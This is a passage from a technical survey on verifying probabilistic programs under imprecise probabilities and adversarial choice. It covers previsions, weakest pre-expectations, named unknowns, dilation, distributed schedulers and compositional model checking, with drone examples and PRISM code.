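$$F^-(h+h') \;\le\; F^-(h) + F^+(h') \;\le\; F^+(h+h').$$

In the two-ticket example, all three expressions equal 1, because whatever wind makes a crash least likely also makes a return to approach most likely.

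### Getting the set back

A prevision stores one number for each payoff, and these numbers determine the set. The example of the drone near the obstacle shows why. Suppose the payoff is 1 on a crash and $t$ on a return to approach. Its expected value is $0.2 + 0.8\,t$ in calm air and $0.5 + 0.5\,t$ in a gust. These are straight lines in $t$ that cross at $t = 1$. $F^+$ follows the gust line up to the crossing and the calm line after it. This upper envelope is convex, meaning that it never rises above the line segment between any two of its points.

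The envelope alone, without the two lines, is enough to recover the convex set. A distribution with crash probability $a$ has the line $a + (1-a)\,t$. At $t = 0$, this line is on or below the envelope only if $a \le 0.5$. For very large $t$, it is on or below the envelope only if its slope $1-a$ is at most 0.8, so $a \ge 0.2$. The lines that fit under the envelope are therefore those with crash probabilities from 0.2 to 0.5, which is exactly the original convex set.

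Goubault-Larrecq proves this in general. One map takes a set of distributions to its supremum $F^+$, and another takes a prevision to the set of all linear previsions below it. Applying both maps to a sublinear prevision returns the same prevision because, by a version of the Hahn–Banach theorem, every point on a convex curve lies on a straight line that never rises above the curve. Applying both to a set returns the same set if it is closed and convex, and otherwise adds the missing mixtures and limits. Both maps are continuous and preserve the order, so a semantics can use either representation. The demonic version uses infimums, compact convex sets and the linear previsions above $F$.

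The demonic version of the theorem places no conditions on the space of outcomes, the angelic version places some, and the version for forks places the strictest.

The conditions for the angelic version changed because the original 2017 paper made a mistake in proving a lemma. The lemma was that if a sublinear prevision $F$ has $F(h) > r$, then some linear prevision below $F$ also has a value above $r$ at $h$. In the picture, this means that the lines come as close to the curve as one likes. The paper assumed only that the space of payoffs is locally convex, which means roughly that every payoff has arbitrarily small convex neighbourhoods. The proof was wrong for distributions whose weights sum to exactly 1.

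The revised paper proves the lemma under an extra condition on the outcomes for that case. Locally compact spaces and complete separable metric spaces both meet the condition, so the theorem still covers every finite model and the ordinary space of a drone's positions and velocities. The condition makes the theorem somewhat less general but rules out hardly any applications. The lemma may be true as first stated, since Goubault-Larrecq knows of no counterexample. He also checked the 17 citing papers that Google Scholar listed on 1 November 2024 and found that no published paper depended on the mistake, though he had to correct one of his own preprints.

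### Why bounds on events are not enough

Storing only the lowest and highest probability of each event would be simpler but loses information, even with three outcomes. An example uses two convex sets of distributions over outcomes $r$, $g$ and $b$. The first is the segment from $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$ to $(0.2, 0.4, 0.4)$. The second contains all distributions that give $r$ a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and $g$ and $b$ each a probability between 0.2 and 0.4.

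Both sets have the same bounds on single outcomes, and therefore on pairs, because the probability of a pair is 1 minus that of the remaining outcome. But their bounds on expected payoff can differ. If the payoff is 1 for $r$, 2 for $g$ and 0 for $b$, the expected payoff is $r + 2g = r + (1-r) = 1$ everywhere on the segment, because $g$ and $b$ are always equally likely there. The second set also contains $(0.4, 0.2, 0.4)$, where the expected payoff reaches the set's minimum of 0.8. An engineer who knows only the event bounds has to allow for the second set, and so can guarantee only 0.8. This guarantee is sound, but it is needlessly weak if the segment describes the real system.

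The same problem arises for a single event, such as a crash, as soon as we split a system into parts. Each outcome of the first part is a starting point for the second, with its own crash probability. For the drone on approach, the outcome near-obstacle has the value 0.625, the probability of a crash from there.

*Basic Operational Preorders for Algebraic Effects in General* (Lopez and Simpson, 2018) illustrates this with two small programs. In program $A$, the adversary chooses between outcome 3 and a fair coin toss that gives outcome 1 or 2. In program $B$, the coin toss comes first. On heads the adversary chooses between 3 and 1, and on tails between 3 and 2. For every set of outcomes, the lowest possible probability is the same in both programs, and so is the highest.

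Suppose that what follows crashes with probability 1/8 after outcome 1, with probability 1 after outcome 2, and with probability 1/4 after outcome 3. In $A$, the adversary's options lead to a crash with probability 1/4 and 9/16. In $B$, it can pick 3 on heads and 2 on tails, for a crash probability of 5/8, or 1 on heads and 3 on tails, for a crash probability of 3/16.

| Followed by the same second part | Lowest crash probability | Highest crash probability |
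|---|---|---|
| program $A$ | 1/4 | 9/16 |
| program $B$ | 3/16 | 5/8 |

An analysis that stored only event bounds would treat $A$ and $B$ as the same and would get at least one of these systems wrong. Previsions distinguish them because they cover every payoff, including the one with values 1/8, 1 and 1/4.

### Weakest pre-expectations

Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan developed a way to compute previsions directly from a program's text, which they described in their 2005 book *Abstraction, Refinement and Proof for Probabilistic Systems*. The calculation starts from a payoff $f$ on final states and works backwards through the commands. *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2023) defines the weakest pre-expectation $\mathrm{wp}(C, f)$ of a program $C$ without adversarial choices as the function that maps each initial state to the expected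 value of $f$ after $C$ has run. With an adversary, it is the worst such expected value. If $f$ measures harm, the rules are as follows.

| Command $C$ | $\mathrm{wp}(C, f)$ |
|---|---|
| assign the value of $e$ to $x$ | $f$ with $e$ in place of $x$ |
| $C_1$, then $C_2$ | $\mathrm{wp}(C_1, \mathrm{wp}(C_2, f))$ |
| $C_1$ with probability $p$, otherwise $C_2$ | $p\,\mathrm{wp}(C_1, f) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{wp}(C_2, f)$ |
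| the adversary picks $C_1$ or $C_2$ | $\max(\mathrm{wp}(C_1, f), \mathrm{wp}(C_2, f))$ |
| if $b$ then $C_1$, else $C_2$ | $\mathrm{wp}(C_1, f)$ where $b$ holds, $\mathrm{wp}(C_2, f)$ elsewhere |

If $f$ measures a benefit, the adversary's rule takes the minimum instead.

A loop has no such direct formula, because nobody knows in advance how many rounds it will run. Its weakest pre-expectation is the least function $X$ that equals $\mathrm{wp}(\text{body}, X)$ in states where the loop continues and $f$ in states where it stops. Finding $X$ exactly may be difficult, but an upper bound requires only a good guess. If a function $I$ satisfies $\mathrm{wp}(\text{body}, I) \le I$ wherever the loop continues and $f \le I$ wherever it stops, then $\mathrm{wp}(\text{loop}, f) \le I$ everywhere. Such an $I$ is called an invariant, and the rule is called Park induction.

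In this example, a drone makes $n$ flights, or fewer if it crashes. To keep the program short, we let the adversary choose between two kinds of weather for each flight, always calm or always gusty, and use the crash probabilities found earlier for those two cases.

```
while n > 0 and not crashed:
    the adversary picks q = 1/46 or q = 1/4
    with probability q: crashed := true
    n := n - 1
```

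The payoff $f$ is 1 if the drone has crashed and 0 otherwise. As a guess, let $I$ be 1 after a crash and $1 - 0.75^n$ before one. The calculation goes through the body from the last line to the first.

1. The assignment to $n$ replaces $n$ by $n-1$, so the value is $1 - 0.75^{n-1}$ if the drone has not crashed and 1 if it has.
2. The random step averages these two values, which gives $q + (1-q)(1 - 0.75^{n-1}) = 1 - (1-q)\,0.75^{n-1}$.
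3. The adversary makes this as large as possible by choosing $q = 1/4$. The result is $1 - 0.75^n$, which is $I$ again.

When the loop stops, either the drone has crashed and both $f$ and $I$ are 1, or $n = 0$ and both are 0. The worst-case crash probability is therefore at most $1 - 0.75^n$, which is about 58 percent for three flights and 94 percent for ten. The proof covers every $n$, whereas value iteration, the standard method of model checkers, would need a separate finite model for each $n$.

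Guesses don't have to be exact. A function that is 1 after a crash and $n/4$ before one also meets both conditions. The resulting bound is useless from four flights on, but it contains no powers, which makes it easier for software to check.

A correct upper bound can fail to be an invariant. *Caesar* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loop that tosses a fair coin, adds 1 to a counter $c$ on heads and stops on tails. The loop adds 1 in total on average, and $I = c + 1$ is a correct upper bound in every state. It is not an invariant, though, because its average value after a toss exceeds its value before. Heads leads to a state with $I = c + 2$ and tails to one with $I = c + 1$, which average to $c + 1.5$. The bound is too loose after tails, when the counter can no longer grow. Setting $I$ to $c$ in that state and to $c + 1$ while the loop is running gives an average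 of exactly $c + 1$, as required.

Lower bounds are harder to prove. Reversing the inequalities would let us wrongly conclude that a drone that hovers forever is certain to land. The loop body changes nothing, so $I = 1$ satisfies $\mathrm{wp}(\text{body}, I) \ge I$, and the condition on final states holds because there are none. A sound lower bound needs more, such as a proof that the loop ends with probability 1, or a calculation that counts only the runs that finish within a fixed number of rounds.

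### Three accounts of a program that agree

We now have three ways to compare programs that mix chance and choice. We can treat each program as an MDP and compare the expected payoffs that an adversary can force. We can also compare the convex sets that the powerdomain semantics assigns to the programs, or use algebraic laws to derive one program from another. If these methods disagreed, a compiler that simplified a program using one of the laws could change the program's worst-case crash probability.

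Lopez and Simpson prove that all three methods give the same ordering of programs. Their programs consist of fair coin tosses and two-way choices, and each returns a natural number or never finishes. With recursion, fair coins can simulate any computable discrete distribution. In the MDP account, program $P$ ranks no higher than program $Q$ if, for every payoff, the lowest expected value that an adversary can force in $P$ is at most the lowest it can force in $Q$. The algebraic account uses the laws of the previous section, a law that ranks the program that never finishes lowest, and a law for limits: if a fair coin between $A$ and $B$ ranks no higher than $B$, then $A$ ranks no higher than $B$. They also prove the result for angelic choice, with suprema instead of infima.

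The proof uses previsions to connect the MDPs with the sets. Lopez and Simpson show that taking an average at each coin toss and a minimum at each choice gives the correct MDP value, even for programs that can run forever. This works because the adversary's strategies form a compact space, so the value of an infinite program is the limit of the values of its finite approximations. A theorem of Keimel and Plotkin links previsions to the convex sets. For the algebra, Lopez and Simpson use the distributive law to move every choice to the front, which leaves the adversary with a single choice among purely random programs.

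Each option at the front is a complete plan with an action for every result of the coin, so the theorem applies to an adversary that sees every toss before it acts. An adversary with a restricted view requires a different semantics. *An Adequacy Theorem Between Mixed Powerdomains and Probabilistic Concurrency (2025)* similarly compares powerdomains with the behaviour of concurrent programs.

### What current verifiers have checked

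Caesar, a tool Schröer and colleagues have developed over five years, automates this style of proof. The user writes a program, the bound to prove and an invariant for each loop. Caesar works backwards through the program to produce a formula that is true if the proof is correct, then passes it to Z3, a solver for logical formulas that include arithmetic. If the proof fails, Caesar points to the responsible lines. It also warns about unsound combinations of rule and bound, such as the one that would appear to prove that the hovering drone lands. Programs may contain both demonic and angelic choices, so they can represent stochastic games. Caesar can also convert some programs into MDPs and pass them to the model checker Storm, which needs no invariants.

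One of the examples is a protocol that sends $k$ packets over a noisy channel, tries each packet up to $m$ times and gives up if all attempts for a packet fail. A single attempt fails with probability 0.01. Caesar proves that the protocol gives up with probability at most

$$1 - (1 - 0.01^m)^k.$$

This has the same form as the bound for $n$ flights. With two attempts each for 100 packets, it comes to about 1 percent.

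Users have also proved exact success probabilities for Michael Rabin's mutual exclusion protocol, in which processes use random numbers to take turns. Others have shown that random walks end with probability 1, and that Ben-Or's protocol for reaching agreement among computers also does under a mild fairness condition on the scheduler. Most test cases take almost no time, but Schröer and colleagues did not publish new timings because the field has no stable set of benchmarks and run times depend heavily on the program and the proof rule. Users must still supply the invariant, which is the difficult part. Schröer and colleagues plan to add automatic methods for finding invariants, including some that use language models.

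Concurrent programs have an adversary even if they contain no choice command, because a scheduler decides which thread runs next. *Contextual Refinement of Higher-Order Concurrent Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version) (2025)* describes a program in which one thread keeps adding 1 to a counter and another reads it once. The value read can be any natural number, depending on the schedule.

The scheduler can also create correlations. Zilberstein, Silva and Tassarotti (2024), in *Probabilistic Concurrent Reasoning in Outcome Logic*, consider a thread that tosses a coin into $x$ and then sets $y$ to 0, while a second thread sets $y$ to 1. A scheduler that sees $x$ can order the two writes so that $y$ always equals $x$. Their logic lets a verifier analyse each thread separately and combine the results, but it restricts which claims about shared variables the results may include. For this program,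 it can prove that $x$ is a fair coin and that $y$ is 0 or 1, but not that the two are independent, which would be false. Their case studies include a concurrent shuffling algorithm. The logic handles only discrete distributions.

*Denotational Semantics for Probabilistic and Concurrent Programs* (Zilberstein, Gorla and Silva, 2025) gives a semantics for such programs when loops may run without limit. Randomised solutions to the dining philosophers problem, in which several processes compete for shared resources, need such loops. These solutions avoid deadlock with probability 1, although an endless run remains possible. For single-threaded programs, the semantics reduces to the convex sets of the previous section.

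An adversary that sees every coin toss is too strong for some algorithms. Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic*, study one that must fix all its choices before the program starts. Their example is a cache that holds one of two memory pages. After every miss, the program randomly picks which page to keep. An adversary that sees the cache can request the missing page each time and cause $n$ misses in $n$ requests, but one that commits in advance achieves this with probability only $1/2^n$.

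Even when the adversary commits to its answers in advance, the values the program receives can depend on the coin. Suppose the program stores a coin toss in $x$, requests a value for $y$ from the adversary only if $x = 0$, and then requests a value for $z$ in either case. The adversary writes down 1 followed by 0. If $x = 1$, the program skips the first request and $z$ gets the 1. If $x = 0$, $y$ gets the 1 and $z$ gets the 0. So $z$ always equals $x$, although the adversary never saw the coin. The logic of Chen and colleagues prevents false proofs here by tracking which random values may have leaked through the number of requests. They used it to verify the cache algorithm and a leader election protocol, and checked the proofs and the underlying theory with the proof assistant Lean.

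These are all randomised algorithms and protocols. Schröer and colleagues list no program with a neural network among Caesar's applications. They expect difficulties with machine learning software because it relies heavily on continuous distributions, which Caesar supports only through approximations that users have to encode.

The assignment rule covers neural controllers in principle, because a network's output is a long arithmetic expression, but substituting that expression into an invariant produces an enormous formula. A common type of network unit outputs either its input or zero, so each unit adds two cases, and 128 such units could give the solver up to $2^{128}$ combinations to consider. Someone would also have to guess an invariant that holds for whatever behaviour the training produced. The invariant rule still applies to neural controllers, and researchers can train a second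 network to find a supermartingale, which is a function whose expected value never rises from one round to the next.

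## Putting parts together: order, shared unknowns and limited views

Engineers rarely model a whole system in one piece. One team may model a drone's autopilot and another the weather, and someone then joins the two models. That person must decide whether an unknown in one part is the same as an unknown in the other, and how much the adversary in one part can learn about the random outcomes in the other. Wrong decisions can give a wrong crash probability even when each part is correct.

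### One unknown or two

Suppose a drone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. In calm air it lands on its pad either way. In a gust it lands one metre left of the pad after passing on the left, and one metre right of it after passing on the right. Nobody has odds for the air. A "shared air" model assumes that the air is the same on both sides:

```
x := unknown
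z := fair coin
if z:   if x then pad else left
else:   if x then pad else right
```

A "separate air" model has an unknown for each side:

```
x := unknown
y := unknown
z := fair coin
if z:   if x then pad else left
else:   if y then pad else right
```

Apart from the drone, these are the two programs with which Liell-Cock and Staton introduce the problem. They describe different sets of distributions.

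| Air on the left | Air on the right | Where the drone lands | Average offset to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| calm | calm | pad | 0 |
| gust | gust | left or right, 1/2 each | 0 |
| gust | calm | left or pad, 1/2 each | +1/2 |
| calm | gust | pad or right, 1/2 each | −1/2 |

The shared-air model allows only the top two rows and their mixtures, so the average offset is always 0. The separate-air model allows all four rows, so the average offset can be anything from −1/2 to 1/2.

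Yet ordinary rules for rewriting programs turn one model into the other. Programmers expect to be able to swap two lines if neither uses the other's result, to add or delete a line whose result nobody uses, and to move a line in front of an "if" when both branches start with it. Starting from shared air:

1. Swap the first two lines, so that the coin toss comes first.
2. Move the line `x := unknown` into both branches.
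3. In the second branch, rename `x` to `y`. The variable exists only inside that branch, so its name should not matter.
4. Add an unused `y := unknown` to the first branch and an unused `x := unknown` to the second.
5. Both branches now start with the same two lines, so move these in front of the "if".
6. Swap the coin toss back behind them.

The result is the separate-air model. Any semantics that obeys all these rules must therefore treat the two models as equal and will get the offset wrong for at least one of them.

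Convex sets of distributions avoid this because the swaps in steps 1 and 6 are invalid for them. As in the coin-guessing game, an adversary that chooses after a coin toss can react to it, so the order matters. Convex sets therefore lack commutativity, the property that independent steps can be swapped. Indexed valuations, the lists that keep branches separate, also lack it.

Simply adding commutativity to the laws for choice and chance would be a disaster. Write $A \cup B$ for a free choice and $A \oplus B$ for a fair coin, and suppose that the order of the options matters in neither. Then

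$$A \cup B = (A \cup B) \oplus (A \cup B) = (A \cup B) \oplus (B \cup A) = (A \oplus B) \cup (B \oplus A) = A \oplus B.$$

The third equality uses commutativity, and the others use only symmetry and the idempotence laws. A choice without odds would then be the same as a fair coin flip, an unsupported assumption that the theory was meant to avoid.

### Naming the unknowns

Liell-Cock and Staton keep all the rewriting rules and give each unknown a name. In the shared-air model, the line becomes `x := unknown(a)`. Renaming the variable in step 3 gives `y := unknown(a)`, which still refers to the same air. The separate-air model uses `unknown(a)` and `unknown(b)`, and no sequence of permitted steps turns one model into the other.

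A model's meaning is now a table with one row for each setting of its named unknowns, and each row holds a distribution. The table for shared air has two rows, and the table for separate air has four. An adversary picks a row, or a random mixture of rows, before any coin is flipped. Joining two models in sequence keeps their names separate, and a component that appears twice needs fresh names for its second copy. The names also prevent the collapse into a fair coin. Swapping the options of a named choice requires swapping "true" and "false" in its setting, so the second equality above no longer holds as written.

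We can join two named models and then compute the convex set of the result, or compute a convex set for each part and then join the sets. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that the set from the first method always lies inside the set from the second, so using names gives bounds that are at least as tight. For example, if we cut the drone model just after the coin toss, joining convex sets lets the adversary choose the air separately for each side of the coin, even when the air is shared. The offset then ranges from −1/2 to 1/2, whereas joining the named models gives an offset of 0.

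The tighter bound is correct only if the environment cannot react. An attacker who watches which way the drone turns and then switches on a fan can produce an average offset of half a metre, and a proof based on the shared-air model would not cover this case. An engineer can allow for such an attacker by using a different name for each thing the attacker might see, as the separate-air model does. The choice of names is therefore a safety assumption that someone has to check against the real system.

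The tables contain more detail than the convex sets do. For example, a program that returns `x` and one that returns "not `x`" have the same convex set but different tables. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that treating any two programs with different tables as equal would mean giving up one of the rules or treating different convex sets as equal. The proof places each program inside a larger one that tosses a fair coin. On heads, the larger program returns the settings of all the unknowns, and on tails it runs the original program. Each row of the table then becomes a separate corner of the larger program's convex set, so if two programs have different tables, their larger programs have different convex sets. The theory so far covers finitely many outcomes and excludes loops that make an unlimited number of unknown choices.

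### Two implementations from 2026

In *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2026) turn the theory into IMP, a Haskell library of about 1,200 lines. The compiler rejects a program that joins two parts that use the same name for an unknown, so nobody can link them by accident.

IMP translates a program into binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes/no questions in which identical parts appear only once. Each coin toss and each named unknown becomes a question. Without unknowns, one pass over the diagram adds up the probabilities of all paths to a given outcome. With unknowns, IMP sets each one to "true" or "false", makes a pass for every combination and keeps the lowest and highest results. This is enough because the result changes linearly with the probability of any single unknown, so the extremes occur at 0 or 1. But $k$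 unknowns require $2^k$ passes, and computing exact bounds is known to be hard in general.

The library has two faster methods. One follows the slope of the result towards a minimum or maximum, and can stop at the wrong one. The other makes a single pass with ranges in place of numbers. Its bounds are sound but can be too wide, because it treats each use of a shared unknown as independent. For the shared-air program with payoffs of 10 and −10, it returns the range from −5 to 5 when the true value is 0. Liell-Cock and Staton timed both methods and the exact one on urns with up to 15 colours in partly unknown proportions. Running time grew exponentially with the number of colours for the exact method and polynomially for the other two, but the slope-following method was accurate only up to nine colours.

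*noDice* does not name its unknowns, and its adversary sees every earlier coin toss. It also builds a decision diagram, but then converts it into an MDP and computes the highest probability of a given output. The questions in the diagram must follow the order of the program, because reordering them would change what the adversary knows. All loops and numbers in a program must be bounded.

Tobias Gürtler and Benjamin Kaminski, who built noDice, compared it with the model checker Storm on an Apple M2 Pro chip. They gave Storm a direct translation of each program into an MDP.

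| Problem | noDice | Storm | MDP states, noDice | MDP states, Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tracking a vehicle over 45 locations | 1.5 s | 8.7 s | 2,200 | 1 million |
| liver diagnosis network (Hepar2) | 0.3 s | 24 s | 2,000 | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ |
| logic puzzle, half of 40 variables unknown | 20 s | over 20 min | 23,000 | $1.2 \times 10^{13}$ |
| patient monitoring network (Alarm) | 162 s | 5 s | 6,900 | $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ |
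| contract exchange with a cheating party | 234 s | 0.3 s | 2,000 | 500,000 |
| packet forwarding, 10,000 rounds | 67 s | 0.08 s | 40,000 | 60,000 |

Gürtler and Kaminski conclude that noDice does best when a state has many variables and Storm does best when it has few, though the Alarm network is an exception. noDice spends almost all of its time building the diagram, so the share of choices with no assigned probabilities hardly affects the total time. None of the test programs contains a trained network.

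### Observations that widen the bounds

People usually expect an observation to reduce uncertainty. With sets of distributions it can do the reverse. Let $X$ be a fair coin and $Y$ an unknown bit that is independent of it, so that $X = 1$ has probability 1/2. Now suppose we learn that $X$ and $Y$ differ. If $Y = 1$ has probability $q$, then

$$\Pr(X = 1 \mid X \ne Y) = \frac{\tfrac12(1-q)}{\tfrac12(1-q) + \tfrac12 q} = 1 - q.$$

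The answer can be anything from 0 to 1, because $q$ can. If we learn instead that $X$ and $Y$ are equal, the answer is $q$, which has the same range. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) defines dilation as this situation, where the bounds on an event widen whatever one observes.

Researchers disagree about whether dilation is a defect. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) treats it as one, because either the original 1/2 looks too precise or the later range looks too imprecise. It proposes adding further layers of confidence about the probabilities themselves, so that the top layer effectively avoids dilation. The natural defence of dilation is that every distribution in the set follows Bayes' rule, and that the observation ties $X$ to something about which we know nothing. But updating each distribution in a set is harder to justify than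 updating a single one. Grove (2009), in *Updating Sets of Probabilities*, shows that a standard list of axioms that justifies Bayes' rule for a single distribution is far from sufficient for a set, and that the longer list needed there is less compelling.

The Monty Hall game has a dilation that seems reasonable. A car is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host opens one of the others to reveal a goat. If the car is behind door 1, the host can open either door, and nobody knows which he prefers. Liell-Cock and Staton compute that switching to the remaining closed door wins with probability exactly 2/3, whatever his preference. Once the contestant sees him open door 2, the probability that switching wins becomes $1/(1+b)$, where $b$ is the probability that he opens door 2 when he has the choice. This lies between 1/2 and 1, and door 3 gives the same range. The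 range widens because how much the contestant learns from an open door depends on the host's preference. The wider range does no harm, since switching is never worse than staying.

In other cases dilation leads to bad decisions. Suppose that, with $X$ and $Y$ as before, a controller can choose between a certain payoff of 0.4 and a gamble that pays 1 if $X = 1$. Before any observation, the gamble guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5. After either observation its guaranteed value is 0, so a controller that then recomputes the worst case takes the 0.4. It would have done better to ignore the observation. The mistake resembles the loose bound for shared air, because the gamble is worthless after "different" only if $q = 1$ and after "equal" only if $q = 0$, and $q$ cannot be both. A monitor that updates its bounds during the flight is open to this mistake, but verifying a finished policy from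 the initial state avoids it, because the adversary must then use the same $q$ for both observations.

*noDice* conditions on an observation by removing the runs that contradict it. Each distribution in the set then has a total weight below 1, so noDice rescales each one separately at the end to make its weights sum to 1. In one example, a vehicle crosses a runway at a speed that the adversary can change at every step, and an imperfect sensor reports that the vehicle is before the runway, then on it, then beyond it. Given those three readings, the highest probability that the vehicle is still on the runway is about 3.6 percent.

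The rescaling has to wait until the end because the adversary can now gain by making observations fail. Suppose a fair coin leads either to a branch that crashes with probability 0.75 or to a branch in which the adversary has two options:

| Option | Chance that the observation succeeds | Crash probability within the branch | Crash probability overall, given success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
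| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.717 |

A is clearly worse for the drone within the branch, but B is worse overall because it removes most of the runs in the safer branch, so the dangerous branch dominates those that remain. A verifier therefore can't find the worst case for each part and combine the results. For the same reason, the weakest pre-expectation calculus, which works backwards through a program one command at a time, can't be extended to handle both observations and choices without odds, as Federico Olmedo and colleagues proved in 2018.

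Rescaling at different points can give different answers even without an adversary. Di Lavore, Román and Széles (2025), in *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative*, return to the Monty Hall game with a host who has no preference. Rescaling once at the end gives the usual 2/3 for switching. If the host's move and the observation form a separate part with its own rescaling, the answer becomes 1/2, which is correct for a host who was forced to open that door. They also prove that only one distributive law turns distributions with possible failures into either a normalised distribution or a failure. This law discards the whole distribution if there is any chance of failure, so it is useless for learning from observations.

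### Adversaries that share what they see

A standard MDP analysis assumes a single adversary that sees the whole state. If separate components make the choices, this assumption lets them cooperate using information that none of them has.

Suppose two drones each toss a fair coin to pick the left or the right lane, and an attacker has planted malware on both. Each copy of the malware sees only its own drone's coin and must name the other drone's lane. The attack succeeds if both copies are right. A single adversary that sees both coins succeeds every time. With separate views, each copy is right only half the time, so the attack succeeds with probability at most 1/2. The attacker can reach 1/2 by programming each copy to name its own drone's lane, since both are then right whenever the coins match. Model checkers would report 1, which is a sound upper bound but twice the true maximum.

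The standard analysis can reject a secrecy protocol that works. In David Chaum's Dining Cryptographers protocol, a group finds out whether one of its members paid for dinner without learning who. *Probabilistic Anonymity and Admissible Schedulers* (2007) shows that the protocol fails to keep the payer anonymous if every adversary is allowed. For example, an adversary that knows who paid and controls the order of the announcements could reveal the payer by always letting them speak first.

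Several groups have therefore restricted what the adversary can see. *Making Random Choices Invisible to the Scheduler* (2007) does so in the modelling language, by letting modellers hide the outcome of a random choice. *Late Weak Bisimulation for Markov Automata* (2012) describes two other restrictions. A partial-information scheduler can tell states apart only by the visible actions available in them. Under a distributed scheduler, each component decides alone, using only what the others have communicated to it. Nancy Lynch and her colleagues met the same difficulty when they composed automata with both kinds of choice. According to *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), they fixed the order of the components in advance and left only the choices within each component to an adversary.

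These restrictions make the models more realistic but much harder to analyse. With an all-seeing adversary, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the highest probability of reaching a given state. In *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited* (2007), Giro and D'Argenio proved that for distributed schedulers no algorithm can compute this probability, or even approximate it to within a given error.

Giro and D'Argenio's proof starts from probabilistic finite automata, which read a word letter by letter and move at random, with odds that depend on the letter. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can approximate the highest probability with which any word leads such a machine to its accepting state. Giro and D'Argenio translate the machine into a system of components. A component that picks letters without seeing the machine's state can do no better than choose a word in advance, so an algorithm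 for distributed schedulers would also solve the problem for automata.

The same argument applies to partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the decision-maker sees only some feature of the state, such as a camera image. A probabilistic automaton is a POMDP in which every state looks the same, and its words are the possible policies. Therefore, no algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a target in every POMDP when the number of steps is unlimited. This holds whether the decision-maker is a controller that seeks the target or an adversary that seeks a crash.

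*On the Expressive Power of Schedulers in Distributed Probabilistic Systems* (Giro and D'Argenio, 2009) proves that random choices do not help distributed schedulers maximise the probability of an event. If a system runs for a fixed number of steps, there are only finitely many schedulers that make no random choices, and a computer could in principle try them all. For unlimited runs, *Distributed probabilistic input/output automata* (Giro and D'Argenio) describes a method that repeatedly applies an ordinary model checker and uses the counterexamples to tighten the bound. Because of the impossibility result, this method cannot guarantee a chosen accuracy. The simplest option is still to accept the looser bound for an adversary that sees everything.

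### Checking the parts separately

Ten components with ten states each can have ten billion joint states when they run in parallel. Compositional model checking tries to avoid building a model of all these joint states.

One approach proves a guarantee for each component under an assumption about the others. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, illustrate it with a sender, a channel and a receiver:

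- The sender has a collision with probability below 0.1.
- If collisions have probability below 0.1, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8.
- If the broadcast has probability at least 0.8, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7.

Together these statements prove that the whole system delivers the message with probability at least 0.7. Each covers a single component and every adversary that respects the assumption, so nobody has to build the joint model. Marta Kwiatkowska and colleagues published the rule in 2013.

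Mertens and colleagues extend such rules to components whose probabilities are themselves uncertain. The rules hold when the probabilities are unknown constants, and also when an opponent called "nature" chooses them at each step from a convex set, provided that nature can remember the past. They do not carry over directly if the sets are not convex or if nature has no memory. Such a rule translates the behaviour of the whole system into behaviour of one component by averaging over what happened in the others, and an average of permitted distributions may lie outside a set that is not convex. Memory matters because nature may react to another component's state, which looks like a reaction to past events when only the first component is observed.

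Multiplying probability bounds, a common shortcut for joining interval models, also introduces a shared unknown that neither component contains. Suppose two independent components each succeed with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Multiplying the bounds gives a range from 0.16 to 0.36 for each of the four joint outcomes. Those ranges allow both components to succeed with probability 0.34 and both to fail with probability 0.34, a correlation that the two components cannot produce, even if nature mixes its choices at random.

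Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues join MDPs one after another, like the stages of a flight. Their paper *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (2023) draws each MDP as a box with entrances and exits and connects the boxes with wires. Their algorithm computes the best expected reward of the whole diagram from results for the boxes. The best choice inside a box depends on what each exit is worth later, so a single number per box is not enough. For example, whether a drone should leave a stage low and fast or high and slow depends on the next stage. The summary of a box must record the trade-offs between its exits, and a later paper, *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (2024), does this with curves of the best achievable combinations. Such a curve contains the same kind of information as a prevision, which gives an extreme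 value for every payoff on the exits. The summary of a stage can be reused wherever that stage occurs.

The evidence for practical gains is limited compared with the theory. Watanabe and colleagues report that their algorithm has performance advantages in experiments. Mertens and colleagues provide theoretical foundations and cite case studies by Kwiatkowska's group as evidence that the approach works in practice. Researchers are also still extending the range of properties that can be verified. Earlier work on string diagrams dealt with rewards and the probability of reaching a target. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) adds the requirement that a system keep returning to a target forever, with probability 1. For example, a patrol drone may have to keep returning to its charging station.

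## How a model checker computes worst-case probabilities

A model checker is a program that computes whether a model satisfies a property, or with what probability. The drone's worst-case crash probability of 0.25 came from two equations in two unknowns, which are easy to solve by hand. But models of real systems often have thousands or millions of states, each with its own equation.

PRISM, Storm and the Modest Toolset are three leading tools. PRISM is written mostly in Java and has a graphical interface. Storm is written in C++ for speed and also has a Python interface. The Modest Toolset is written in C#, and its model checker is called mcsta. All three read a description of the model, list its states, simplify the resulting graph and solve the equations numerically. They report a probability and can provide an adversary that attains it.

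### From a description to a list of states

Many tools accept the PRISM language, in which the drone model looks like this:

```
mdp
module drone
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 approach, 1 near-obstacle, 2 goal, 3 crash
  [calm] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=1);
  [gust] s=0 -> 0.6:(s'=2) + 0.4:(s'=1);
  [calm] s=1 -> 0.8:(s'=0) + 0.2:(s'=3);
  [gust] s=1 -> 0.5:(s'=0) + 0.5:(s'=3);
  [stop] s>=2 -> true;
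endmodule
```

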